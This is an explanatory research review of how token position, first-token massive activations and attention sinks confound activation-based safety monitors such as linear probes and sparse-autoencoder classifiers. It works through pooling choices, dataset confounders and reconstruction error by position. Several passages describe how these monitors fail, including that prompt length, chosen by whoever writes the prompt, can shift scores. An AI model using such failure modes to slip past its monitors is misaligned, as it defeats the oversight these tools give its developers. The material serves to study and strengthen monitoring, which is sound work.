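# Token position as a confounder in activation-based safety monitors

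## What an activation monitor reads and how position can mislead it

An activation-based monitor is a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, not its text, to flag unsafe inputs or outputs. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each token, or piece of text, to predict what comes next. Since the model computes them anyway, the monitor needs little extra computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got results comparable to those of medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the monitors Google runs in Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. At Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026)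 built a monitor that scores every token of an AI agent's session, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test transcripts, with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign ones.

Activations also depend on a token's position in the text. The activation vector at the first token is often far larger than the rest, and other properties change gradually along the text. Harmful and benign prompts in a training set often differ in length and layout, so a monitor's score can separate the two classes because of position or length rather than harmful content. This is called position confounding. Few studies have measured how the first token affects a safety monitor. Much of the concern is based on measurements of activations combined with reasoning about how a classifier would respond to them.

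### Tokens, layers and the causal mask

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model). This vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector kept for each token and updated by each layer of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one update as

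new h = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Here F is either an attention block, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. RMSNorm divides the vector by its norm ‖h‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of entries. Every block therefore receives vectors with the same norm, although RMSNorm does not rescale the stream itself.

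A causal mask gives later tokens zero weight in attention, so the activation at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. Llama models also rotate the vectors inside attention by an amount that depends on position, so the activation depends on the tokens' order as well as their identity.

Because of the causal mask, the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt, and its position equals the prompt's length. The first token's activation can draw only on that token. Some models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every input, so their activation at position one is the same for every prompt, harmful or benign, and holds no information about the request.

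A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream, usually at the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All (2026)* reports that activations at the affected token can reach hundreds or even thousands of times the level of those at other tokens. Early feed-forward blocks produce massive activations, and Sun and colleagues found them only in the intermediate layers, which monitors also tend to read. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and took the activations before normalization, with their norms intact.

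### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe scores an activation by its dot product with a learned direction w, plus a constant b:

s = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A logistic function can map s to a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises a flag when that value passes a threshold. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two common ways to find w. Logistic regression fits a boundary between the classes, while the difference of means subtracts the average benign activation from the average harmful one.

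Other monitors first pass the activation through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In its standard form the encoder computes z and the decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ:

z = f(E(h − c) + e)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, c and e are constant vectors, and f sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, which is active on some tokens and zero on the rest. Each column of D is the direction that the corresponding latent adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping few latents active.

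In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI trained a dictionary of about 512,000 latents. Their activation function was TopK, which keeps the 64 largest values per token. For monitoring, they replaced it with JumpReLU, which keeps any value above a fixed threshold, so that a latent's value no longer depends on the other latents. They then ranked latents by how much their average value differed between the classes and fitted a linear probe to about a thousand of them. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) select latents in the same way but note that latents do not share a scale, so the ranking can favour a latent with large values that discriminates poorly over one with small values that discriminates well.

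### From many tokens to one decision

A prompt of n tokens yields n activations, and someone has to choose the read position, the token or tokens whose activations the monitor uses. Pooling combines values from many tokens into one. Leaving out the constant b, the common choices in McKenzie and colleagues come to this:

| Reading | Score of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Last token | w · hₙ |
| Mean | the average of w · hₜ over all tokens |
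| Max | the largest w · hₜ |
| Attention | the weighted average of w · hₜ, with weights from a softmax over q · hₜ |

In attention pooling, q is a second learned vector, and the softmax turns the values q · hₜ into positive weights that sum to one.

"Max pooling" can also mean taking the largest value in each dimension across the tokens and then applying the direction, as in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026). The pooled vector can then mix entries from different tokens and match no single token's activation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also uses this version and describes it as more sensitive to outliers than the mean.

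Evaluations often report AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, with 0.5 for guessing. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of harmful examples caught when the threshold flags 1% of benign ones. With 1,000 benign prompts, that threshold depends on the ten highest benign scores, so a few inflated ones can greatly reduce the TPR while barely changing the AUROC. On Llorente-Saguer's test set, ShieldGemma, a text-based safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR.

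### The score is norm times cosine

For any two vectors, the dot product equals the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them:

w · h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos(w, h)

If w has norm 1, the score is the activation's norm times the cosine of its angle with w. At a cosine of 0.02, a token whose activation has norm 50 scores 1, and one with norm 2,000 scores 40, though both are at the same angle to the harm direction, about one degree short of perpendicular. A cosine that small can arise by chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A token unrelated to harm can therefore get a very high score just because its activation has a large norm.

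Normalizing the activation removes this effect. RMSNorm in 4,096 dimensions would give both tokens a norm of 64 and a score of 1.28. Alfano and colleagues put an RMSNorm before their monitor for each layer it reads. Normalization doesn't change the angle between the activation and w, so a first token whose activation happens to point along w will still score high.

How much the norm matters depends on which tokens the monitor reads. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested its effect on a probe that detects violations of written rules. When the probe scored the final token, using the cosine alone instead of the plain dot product changed the AUROC by no more than 0.001. The norm by itself did little better than chance. This suggests that norm is a minor concern for last-token monitors on similar data, but it leaves open what happens when a monitor pools over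 all tokens, including the first.

### Artifact, confounder and legitimate signal

An artifact distorts the measurement for both classes alike. Bajwa and Poesio found one in the data for a probe of high-stakes situations, where chat-template markers made up 53% of a training example's tokens. The markers were the same in both classes, so they carried no information about the label. Bajwa and Poesio excluded them because they diluted the pooled signal.

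A confounder is a feature that predicts the label but isn't what the monitor is meant to detect. Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions on harmful instructions from AdvBench and benign, everyday ones from Alpaca. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this confounder by stripping the punctuation before extracting any activations.

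The structure behind that example is general. Researchers commonly take harmful prompts from one collection and benign prompts from another, and the choice of collection then fixes more than the label:

dataset source → label

dataset source → prompt length and format → activations → score

Harmful content can affect a probe's score through the activations, but so can format, such as a final full stop, and length, which changes how many tokens enter a mean and where the last token falls. Training favours whichever of these features separates the examples. The correlation between final full stops and the harmful label was measured in AdvBench and Alpaca, and we can infer that a probe would have exploited it. This inference is strong for a probe that reads the last token, because that token would have been the full stop. Such a probe would have performed very well on AdvBench and Alpaca but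 failed on HarmBench, another harmful set in Llorente-Saguer's evaluation, whose prompts had no final punctuation to strip.

*UNMASK (2026)*, a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, makes the same distinction formally. An attribute a is spuriously correlated with a label y when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y) in the training data, but a trained model may rely on only some of these attributes. Unequal prompt lengths therefore make confounding possible but don't prove it. Length can also be a weak predictor of the label. In the compliance data of Sadhu and colleagues, text length alone gave an AUROC of 0.566. However, *Probing the Probes (2025)* found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept without being causally necessary for it.

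A monitor can also use position legitimately. Sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false claim, can occur only in the assistant's reply, so Bajwa and Poesio restricted their sycophancy probe to the reply's tokens. Position then determines which tokens the probe reads, but doesn't indicate whether the reply is sycophantic.

Papers do not all use these terms in the same way. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts (2021)* defines a dataset artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but not in practice, which is a confounder as defined above. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans (2026)* prefers "confounder" as the broader term, because a misleading feature need not be an artifact. The definitions also classify some features differently. If attackers' prompts are longer than ordinary ones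 in both training and deployment, length is not an artifact under the 2021 definition, but it is still spurious under the definition in *Probing the Probes*, since a short request can be just as harmful. The stricter definition seems right for a safety monitor, because whoever writes the prompt also chooses its length.

### How a constant outlier does damage

A BOS token's activation is identical in both classes, so it cannot by itself predict the label, but it can still make a monitor fail. The cases below are calculations, not measurements, and use the first token from the example above, which has a score of 40.

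Suppose the first token scores 40 in every prompt, and the other tokens score 1 each in a benign prompt and 2 each in a harmful one. Under max pooling both prompts score 40, so the scores don't separate them and the AUROC is 0.5. Attention pooling has the same problem. If the query vector q also has a cosine of 0.02 with each token, the softmax weights are proportional to e⁴⁰ for the first token and e¹ for each of the others, so the first token gets practically all the weight. Reading only the last token avoids the direct effect. A sparse autoencoder is affected earlier, during training, because a vector with 40 times the norm contributes 1,600 times the squared error for the same relative error.

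With mean pooling, the outlier's effect depends on prompt length. If both prompts have 20 tokens, the benign one averages 2.95 and the harmful one 3.90. If the harmful prompt has 80 tokens instead, its average falls to 2.48, below the benign prompt's 2.95. The outlier is the same in every prompt, but dividing by the number of tokens makes it contribute less to the average in longer prompts. It therefore becomes a confounder when length differs between the classes.

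Training can reduce this problem or make it worse. A difference of means cancels whatever the two classes share, so the first-token outlier drops out of w when all prompts have equal length. But if benign prompts have 20 tokens and harmful ones have 80, the first token contributes a vector of norm 100 to the benign average and one of norm 25 to the harmful average. The difference has norm 75, larger than an ordinary token's activation norm of 50, so the learned "harm direction" points largely along the outlier. Excluding the first token before pooling removes this difference.

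## Why the first token carries an outsized activation

The outlier in the calculations above had 40 times the norm of an ordinary token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) found a ratio of about 14 in the two models it measured. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first token's norm was 20 after the first layer, about 594 from the sixth layer to the twenty-first, and 248 after the last. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, it reached 265 by the sixth layer and was 326 after the last. When prompts began with a BOS token, the first token's activations in both models were identical across eight prompts.

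The first token differs from ordinary tokens far more in its largest entries than in its norm. In Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary token has a norm of about 42 spread over 3,072 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.8 in size. A first token with a norm of 594 concentrated in a few dimensions must have entries in the hundreds. Papers therefore describe massive activations as hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal, although the norm, which sets the scale of a probe's score, is only about 14 times larger here.

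### How the first token gets its spike

Sun and colleagues traced the mechanism step by step, mainly in Llama-2-7B. It starts with attention. Each attention block has several heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head compares that token's query vector with the key vectors of all tokens up to and including it, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. The first token has only itself to attend to, so its weight is always 1 and the head outputs its own value vector. For this token the whole attention block reduces to a fixed linear map:

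attention output at token 1 = M · RMSNorm(h₁)

The matrix M combines the value and output matrices of all the heads and is the same for every prompt. It turns the first token's vector toward a particular direction, and an early feed-forward block amplifies whatever points that way. In Llama models this block computes

F(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to zero. Sun and colleagues found that for the first token in Llama-2-7B, SiLU's output was close to its input. Both factors are then linear in x, so their product is quadratic, and in the few dimensions that spike it comes to roughly

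F(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)²

where λₖ is a large constant for dimension k and s is a direction that all the spiking dimensions have in common. Doubling the part of x that lies along s quadruples the output. Since s is common to these dimensions, they spike together and in nearly fixed ratios.

The quadratic formula is less general than it looks. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the SiLU approximation in six models and found that it held approximately only in Llama-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the cosine between SiLU's input and output was 0.23, where the approximation needs a value near 1. They trace the spike to a single entry of the feed-forward block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B this is entry 894, which averaged 8.8 for the first token. When they fed the block random vectors and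 put the largest value in entry 894, massive activations appeared. Putting the same value in entry 0 or entry 1742 had no such effect. Their analysis also gives an output that grows with the square of the input along a fixed direction, so the dispute is about how the amplifier works in each model. Both groups locate it in an early feed-forward block:

| Model | Number of layers | Layer that creates the spike |
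|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 |
| QwQ-32B | 64 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 |

The residual stream then carries the spike forward, because each later block only adds to the stream. The middle blocks add values to the spiking dimensions that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the spike. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B this happens in layers 35 and 36, so a monitor that reads any layer from 7 to 34 reads the spike at full size. The layer that McKenzie and colleagues read in Llama-3.3-70B would also carry the full spike if that model follows the same pattern.

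Almost any token develops a massive activation when it comes first. Sun and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and in each model at least 98.4% of them developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data. The tokens that developed massive activations in first position rarely did so at later positions.

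### How the spike becomes an attention sink

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention whatever its content. The name comes from work on running models more efficiently on long streams of text, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Dropping the first few tokens of a long text from a model's cache increased its prediction error by orders of magnitude, and keeping four initial tokens in the cache prevented the increase.

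Normalization links the spike to the sink. RMSNorm divides the first token's vector by a norm that comes almost entirely from the spiking dimensions, which shrinks every other entry to nearly zero and leaves a few moderate values in fixed ratios. In Llama-2-7B, the activations of different spiking tokens differed before the amplifying block but had cosines close to 1 with one another after it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes the same convergence in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, so the constant vector can't simply come from a constant input.

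Because the first token's vector is nearly constant, so is its key. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens point closer to this key than to any other, so the softmax gives it most of the weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the first token's keys in LLaMA3-8B are shorter than those of other tokens but have a much higher cosine similarity with the queries, so the angle is responsible for the high weight. The first token's value vectors are also short, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

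Most of these studies count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, Gu and colleagues found sinks in 99.0% of the heads in the LLaMA3-8B base model and 98.9% of those in the chat model trained from it. A monitor on the chat model must therefore be designed to handle the same sinks as one on the base model.

Experiments support the claim that a token develops the spike and sink because it attends only to itself. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from about 0 to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0 to 51% in Qwen2-7B, and massive activations also appeared there. In Mistral-7B-v0.3 the share rose only from 4% to 15%. They attribute the effect to the lack of mixing, since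 such a token receives only its own value vector. Repeating one token has the same effect without any intervention, because averaging identical value vectors leaves them unchanged. In Llama-3.2-3B, run without BOS, a text made of one repeated token had massive activations at every position. A monitor that excludes only the first token could therefore leave in other outliers when a prompt opens with a repeated word and the model uses no BOS token.

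The mechanism also narrows down what a probe picks up from the first token. In Llama 3 8B the spiking dimensions are 788, 1384 and 4062. Since they hold nearly all of the vector, the probe's score at that token is close to

s₁ ≈ w₇₈₈h₇₈₈ + w₁₃₈₄h₁₃₈₄ + w₄₀₆₂h₄₀₆₂ + b

Three of the probe's 4,096 weights therefore largely determine whether the first token scores high, low or near zero. This follows from the measured shape of the activation, but none of these studies tested it on a safety monitor. The same outlier enters pooled scores and the training of sparse autoencoders.

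### Full stops and newlines

Massive activations and sinks sometimes appear at delimiters such as full stops and newlines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the learned scaling weights in RMSNorm, one per dimension, which the formula in the previous section left out. The embeddings of delimiter tokens (their input vectors) point in nearly the same direction as these weights, so normalization makes their vectors unusually large. Several heads in the early layers then give most of a delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself, regardless of what came before. This leaves the delimiter almost as isolated as the first token, so the same fixed map and amplifier produce a massive activation there.

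The forced self-attention experiment makes this route plausible, since it created sinks in the middle of a text, but Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their account covers delimiters that become sinks naturally. The risk for a monitor is that it may read activations at a delimiter, as it would have for the AdvBench prompts that all ended in a full stop. If that full stop had massive activations, its vector would be nearly the same for every prompt and would reveal little about the request. These experiments don't show how often this happens at the end of real prompts.

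### What happens without the BOS token

Both the BOS token and the first position can produce a sink. When Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the sixteenth token in Llama-2-7B, they found sinks in 92% of heads at the first position, which now held an ordinary token, and in 76% at the sixteenth, which now held BOS. Gu and colleagues proved that when a text begins with several copies of one token, all the copies have identical activations in models with rotary or no position encoding. If a monitor's software adds a BOS token to a prompt that already has one, the second copy is as large an outlier as the first, and excluding one position leaves the other outlier in the data.

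Removing BOS altogether has very different effects in different models. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured the share of heads with a sink at the first position:

| Model | With BOS | Without BOS | Without BOS, ignoring the first two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

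The Llama models rebuild the sink within two layers, using whichever token comes first, but Mistral depends on BOS itself. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text, so later tokens soon cannot attend to the first one. This explanation fits the numbers, but they did not test it by training matching models with and without the window.

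Training data alone can create the same dependence. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about 120 million parameters. When BOS always came first in training, removing it afterwards cut the share of heads with a sink from 90.8% to 0.05% and raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without BOS had sinks in 65% of its heads, whether or not a token was added in front. Leaving BOS out to remove the outlier is therefore risky, since it can damage the model whose activations the monitor reads.

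The evidence favours a positional sink in Llama models, although one result goes against this. Ruscio and colleagues replaced BOS with a random uncommon token in Llama-3.2-1B and report that the sink disappeared, with less than 5% of attention on the first position. They conclude that the sink belongs to the token and not to the position. But Peng and colleagues found sinks in 79.5% of heads in the same model without BOS, and the vocabulary test by Sun and colleagues also supports a positional sink in larger Llama models. In Ruscio and colleagues' own data, an ordinary token in first position received 59% of the attention in one head after they moved BOS further along.

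GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, also produces an outsized activation at the first token, but through a different mechanism. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position one into massive activations. These activations align with the query bias, a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. Giving the first token the position vector of the second reduced the average attention on it from 0.563 to 0.017. Removing the query bias reduced it to 0.251, while erasing the token's own embedding left it almost unchanged at 0.561. Llama models have no learned position vectors, and many models with attention sinks have no query bias, so a fix that targets one part of this circuit may do nothing in another model.

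### What sinks are for

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. A head that sends most of its attention to a sink, a token with a short value vector, changes almost nothing. They tested this in Google's open model Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' activations when the prompt had no beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Sinks are also more common in larger models, as the theory predicts. With a stricter threshold of 80% of attention, they found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

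The Gemma experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing BOS from a model trained with it can disrupt far more than mixing, as the loss of 7.56 in the small models shows. The evidence from training length is mixed. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and many in models trained on longer texts. But when Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with maximum lengths from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the share of heads with sinks stayed between 42% and 46%. Leaving the first 1,024 positions out of the training objective cut the share to 13%. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction.

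Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a bias on the keys. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read still has to put its attention somewhere, and the first token's key takes up the excess. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which doesn't have this constraint, sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters. This is the cleanest of the tests because removing the supposed cause also removed the effect. The explanation is compatible with the over-mixing account, which explains why it is useful for a head to be able to switch off. The softmax constraint explains why switching off requires a token to absorb the attention.

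In a third account, which Sun and colleagues summarize, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues hold that massive activations cause both the sinks and a "compression valley", a stretch of middle layers where a text's activations occupy few dimensions. Arithmetic supports the link to compression. If one token has 14 times the norm of each of 63 others, it accounts for 76% of the total squared norm, so a single direction dominates the set. But Sun and colleagues trained models with strong sinks and only small massive activations, so sinks do not need this compression.

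All three accounts imply that the sink token holds little of the prompt's content. Ruscio and colleagues checked this by using classifiers to predict which of four topics a Wikipedia passage was about. Accuracy at the positions that drew the most attention was no better than the 25% expected from guessing, while the best positions elsewhere reached about 41%.

### Position effects beyond the first token

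Most current models, like Llama, rotate queries and keys according to their position, a method known as rotary position encoding (RoPE). Write R(m) for the rotation at position m. The score between a query at m and a key at n is then

(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k

With relative position encoding, the attention score between two tokens depends on their positions only through the distance between them, so a model should not be able to tell a word at position 50 from the same word at position 100 except through the surrounding text. Ruscio and colleagues show that information about absolute position still enters the model in two ways.

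The causal mask is one path by which position affects attention. At position i, the softmax divides by a sum of i terms. If all the scores were equal, each token would receive a fifth of the attention at position 5 and a hundredth at position 100. The other path is the residual stream, whose vectors already vary with position by the time later layers turn them into queries and keys.

To measure the leak, they predicted attention scores from relative distance alone, then added absolute position and recorded how much more of the variance the prediction explained. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gain was 0.296 for the first five tokens, 0.080 for the next seven, 0.032 for the next thirteen, and 0.016 or less after that. When they switched off the causal mask, the average gain fell to 35% of its original value in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 9% in Qwen-2.5-3B. They attribute the remaining gain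 to the residual stream. The split between the mask and the residual stream is approximate because the models were trained only with the mask.

Mixing also makes the output of attention shrink along the text. Peng and colleagues model the value vectors as having norm 1 and an average cosine of a² with one another. If a head gives them weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected squared norm of its output is

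a² + (1 − a²)(p₁² + p₂² + …)

The sum of the squared attention weights equals 1 for the first token. As attention spreads over more tokens, this sum falls and so does the norm of the attention output. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, run without BOS, the norm fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth.

These measurements are of attention, so applying them to monitors is an inference. The drift is concentrated in the first 25 tokens, which make up all of a 25-token prompt but a tenth of a 250-token one. If harmful prompts are longer than benign ones, a mean over the remaining tokens could reflect the difference in length even after the monitor excludes the first token. Subtracting a "position direction" is unlikely to solve this. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicted position in Llama-3.2-1B, the leak fell by only 3%,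 compared with 17% when they switched off 52 random heads.

The first token can also affect activations at later positions. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no BOS token, Ruscio and colleagues varied only the first word of a prompt and examined one head's output 64 tokens later. The identity of that word explained 91% of the variance along the output's main direction. This should matter less in chat prompts, because the template normally puts the same marker first.

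### Architectures with weaker sinks or spikes

Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but design choices can separate them. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one feature at a time:

| Design | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama design | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
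| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on attention output, computed from the current activation | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate on attention output, fixed after training | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Standard design, trained only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately, so a large value in one dimension cannot shrink the others. The gate multiplies the output of attention by learned factors, which lets a head contribute nothing without attending to the first token. All of these models predicted text about as well as the standard one.

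For monitors, the size of the largest activation matters more than the share of attention heads with a sink. The model trained on late positions had few sinks but an outlier ten times the usual size, while the DynamicTanh model had many sinks but a small outlier. The first token of a new model described as "sink-free" may therefore still distort a probe.

Kiya and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as signs that large developers now try to reduce both phenomena. Many recent models also replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined 12 such public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. Massive activations persisted in all of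 them, but in a different pattern, peaking just before each full attention layer. In test models of 1.3 billion parameters, the layers between two peaks kept only 7% to 27% of the peak activation when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% to 93% when one in three did.

In a hybrid model, moving a monitor by one layer could change the size of the outlier severalfold. Qwen3.5 has gates on its full attention layers and still shows the peaks, which matches Su and colleagues' training runs, where such gates weakened the spikes without removing them. Deleting the outliers from the model is not an option, because average accuracy on standard tests fell by 22% to 64% when Su and colleagues removed the four largest entries at the input of every full attention layer. A monitor, however, can leave those entries out of its own copy of the activations without affecting the model. That would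 remove the spike but not the gradual drift along the text, because even a model without sinks or spikes has a causal mask.

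## Reconstruction error by position in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, GPT-4 and Gemma 2

A monitor that reads a sparse autoencoder's latents can use only the information the autoencoder captures, and autoencoders capture activations at some token positions better than at others. An early measurement comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), in which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and a series of models up to GPT-4. The largest autoencoder, for GPT-4, had 16 million latents. All the texts were 64 tokens long.

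The first measure was each dictionary's normalized error, which is its squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and guessing the average scores 1. The second measure was how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

The norm at the first position was more than ten times that at other positions, except in the early layers and the final layer of GPT-2 small. Normalized error was far lower there than anywhere else. But in the layers with these large norms, the reconstruction raised the loss far more at the first position, where the model predicts the second token, than at other positions. Among the remaining tokens, error rose with position. Gao and colleagues note that their results were either similar in GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 models or came from only one of them,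 so some of these patterns may hold only for GPT-2 small.

### Low error and high damage at the same token

These findings seem to conflict, since a more accurate reconstruction should do less damage. They are consistent if the first token's activation combines a large spike, which later tokens use as an attention sink, with a much smaller part that the model needs to predict the second token.

If the whole activation has 14 times the norm of an ordinary one, as in Llama-3.2-3B, and the small part is as large as an ordinary activation, then the small part accounts for about 0.5% of the squared norm. A dictionary that perfectly reconstructed only the spike would therefore have a relative error of about 0.5%. Despite this low error, it would leave out the part that the prediction depends on after the model's last layers cancel the spike.

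Gao and colleagues propose much the same explanation, that the large component mainly serves attention at later tokens and matters little for the current prediction. Their layer-by-layer results support this. In the very early layers and the final layer of GPT-2 small, the first token's norm is closer to normal, and its error and effect on the loss were also more typical. A direct test would replace each part separately.

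The first token's reconstruction error is low because its activation hardly varies from one text to the next. The token did not get extra weight in training, since Gao and colleagues first scaled every activation to a norm of 1.

They suggest that error rises at later positions because the residual stream holds more features there. A TopK dictionary allows the same number of active latents at every token, so a token with more features to represent would lose more of them. This could matter for a monitor that reads the last token. If harmful prompts are longer than benign ones, the dictionary would represent their last token less completely, though none of these studies measured the effect on a harm classifier.

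### Gemma 2 without the special tokens

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the position analysis with the outlier removed. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's open suite of more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the BOS token, the end-of-sequence token and padding from both training and evaluation.

Reconstruction error still depended on position. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, it started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For the residual stream, it kept rising but gradually levelled off. For attention outputs, it was almost flat after 100 tokens, and for feed-forward outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention does more when there is more context, while feed-forward blocks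 do a lot of local work, such as recognizing short sequences of words.

BOS cannot explain this rise, because it was in neither the training data nor the evaluation. One simple explanation is the causal mask. The token right after BOS can attend only to BOS and itself, so that position has only as many possible activations as the vocabulary has tokens. The next position has the square of that number. A large dictionary can store a large share of the possible activations at the first of these positions, but only a very small share at later ones.

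Unlike in OpenAI's result, reconstructions in Gemma 2 increased the loss slightly less at the first few tokens than at later ones, especially in the residual stream, although the measurements were noisy. This would be expected if the spike caused the extra loss in GPT-2. Leaving BOS out therefore removes the anomaly at the first position, but the error still rises gradually along the text.

### How much one token can weigh in training

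Without any scaling, the first token can dominate a dictionary's training. Take a text of 1,024 tokens in which 1,023 have norm 50 and one has norm 2,000:

1,023 × 50² = 2,557,500

1 × 2,000² = 4,000,000

The single token holds 61% of the total squared norm. If the dictionary makes the same relative error on every token, that token also contributes 61% of the squared error, and training will put a similar share of its effort into reducing it. The share depends heavily on the length of the text, since each text has only one first token:

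| Tokens in the text | First token has 40 times the usual norm | First token has 14 times the usual norm |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 96% | 76% |
| 128 | 93% | 61% |
| 1,024 | 61% | 16% |
| 4,096 | 28% | 5% |

These shares describe the start of training. An almost constant vector is easy to learn, so its error and influence fall quickly. But small relative errors on a large vector still produce a large squared error. A relative squared error of 1% on the outlier is an absolute squared error of 40,000, as much as leaving 16 ordinary tokens out of the reconstruction entirely.

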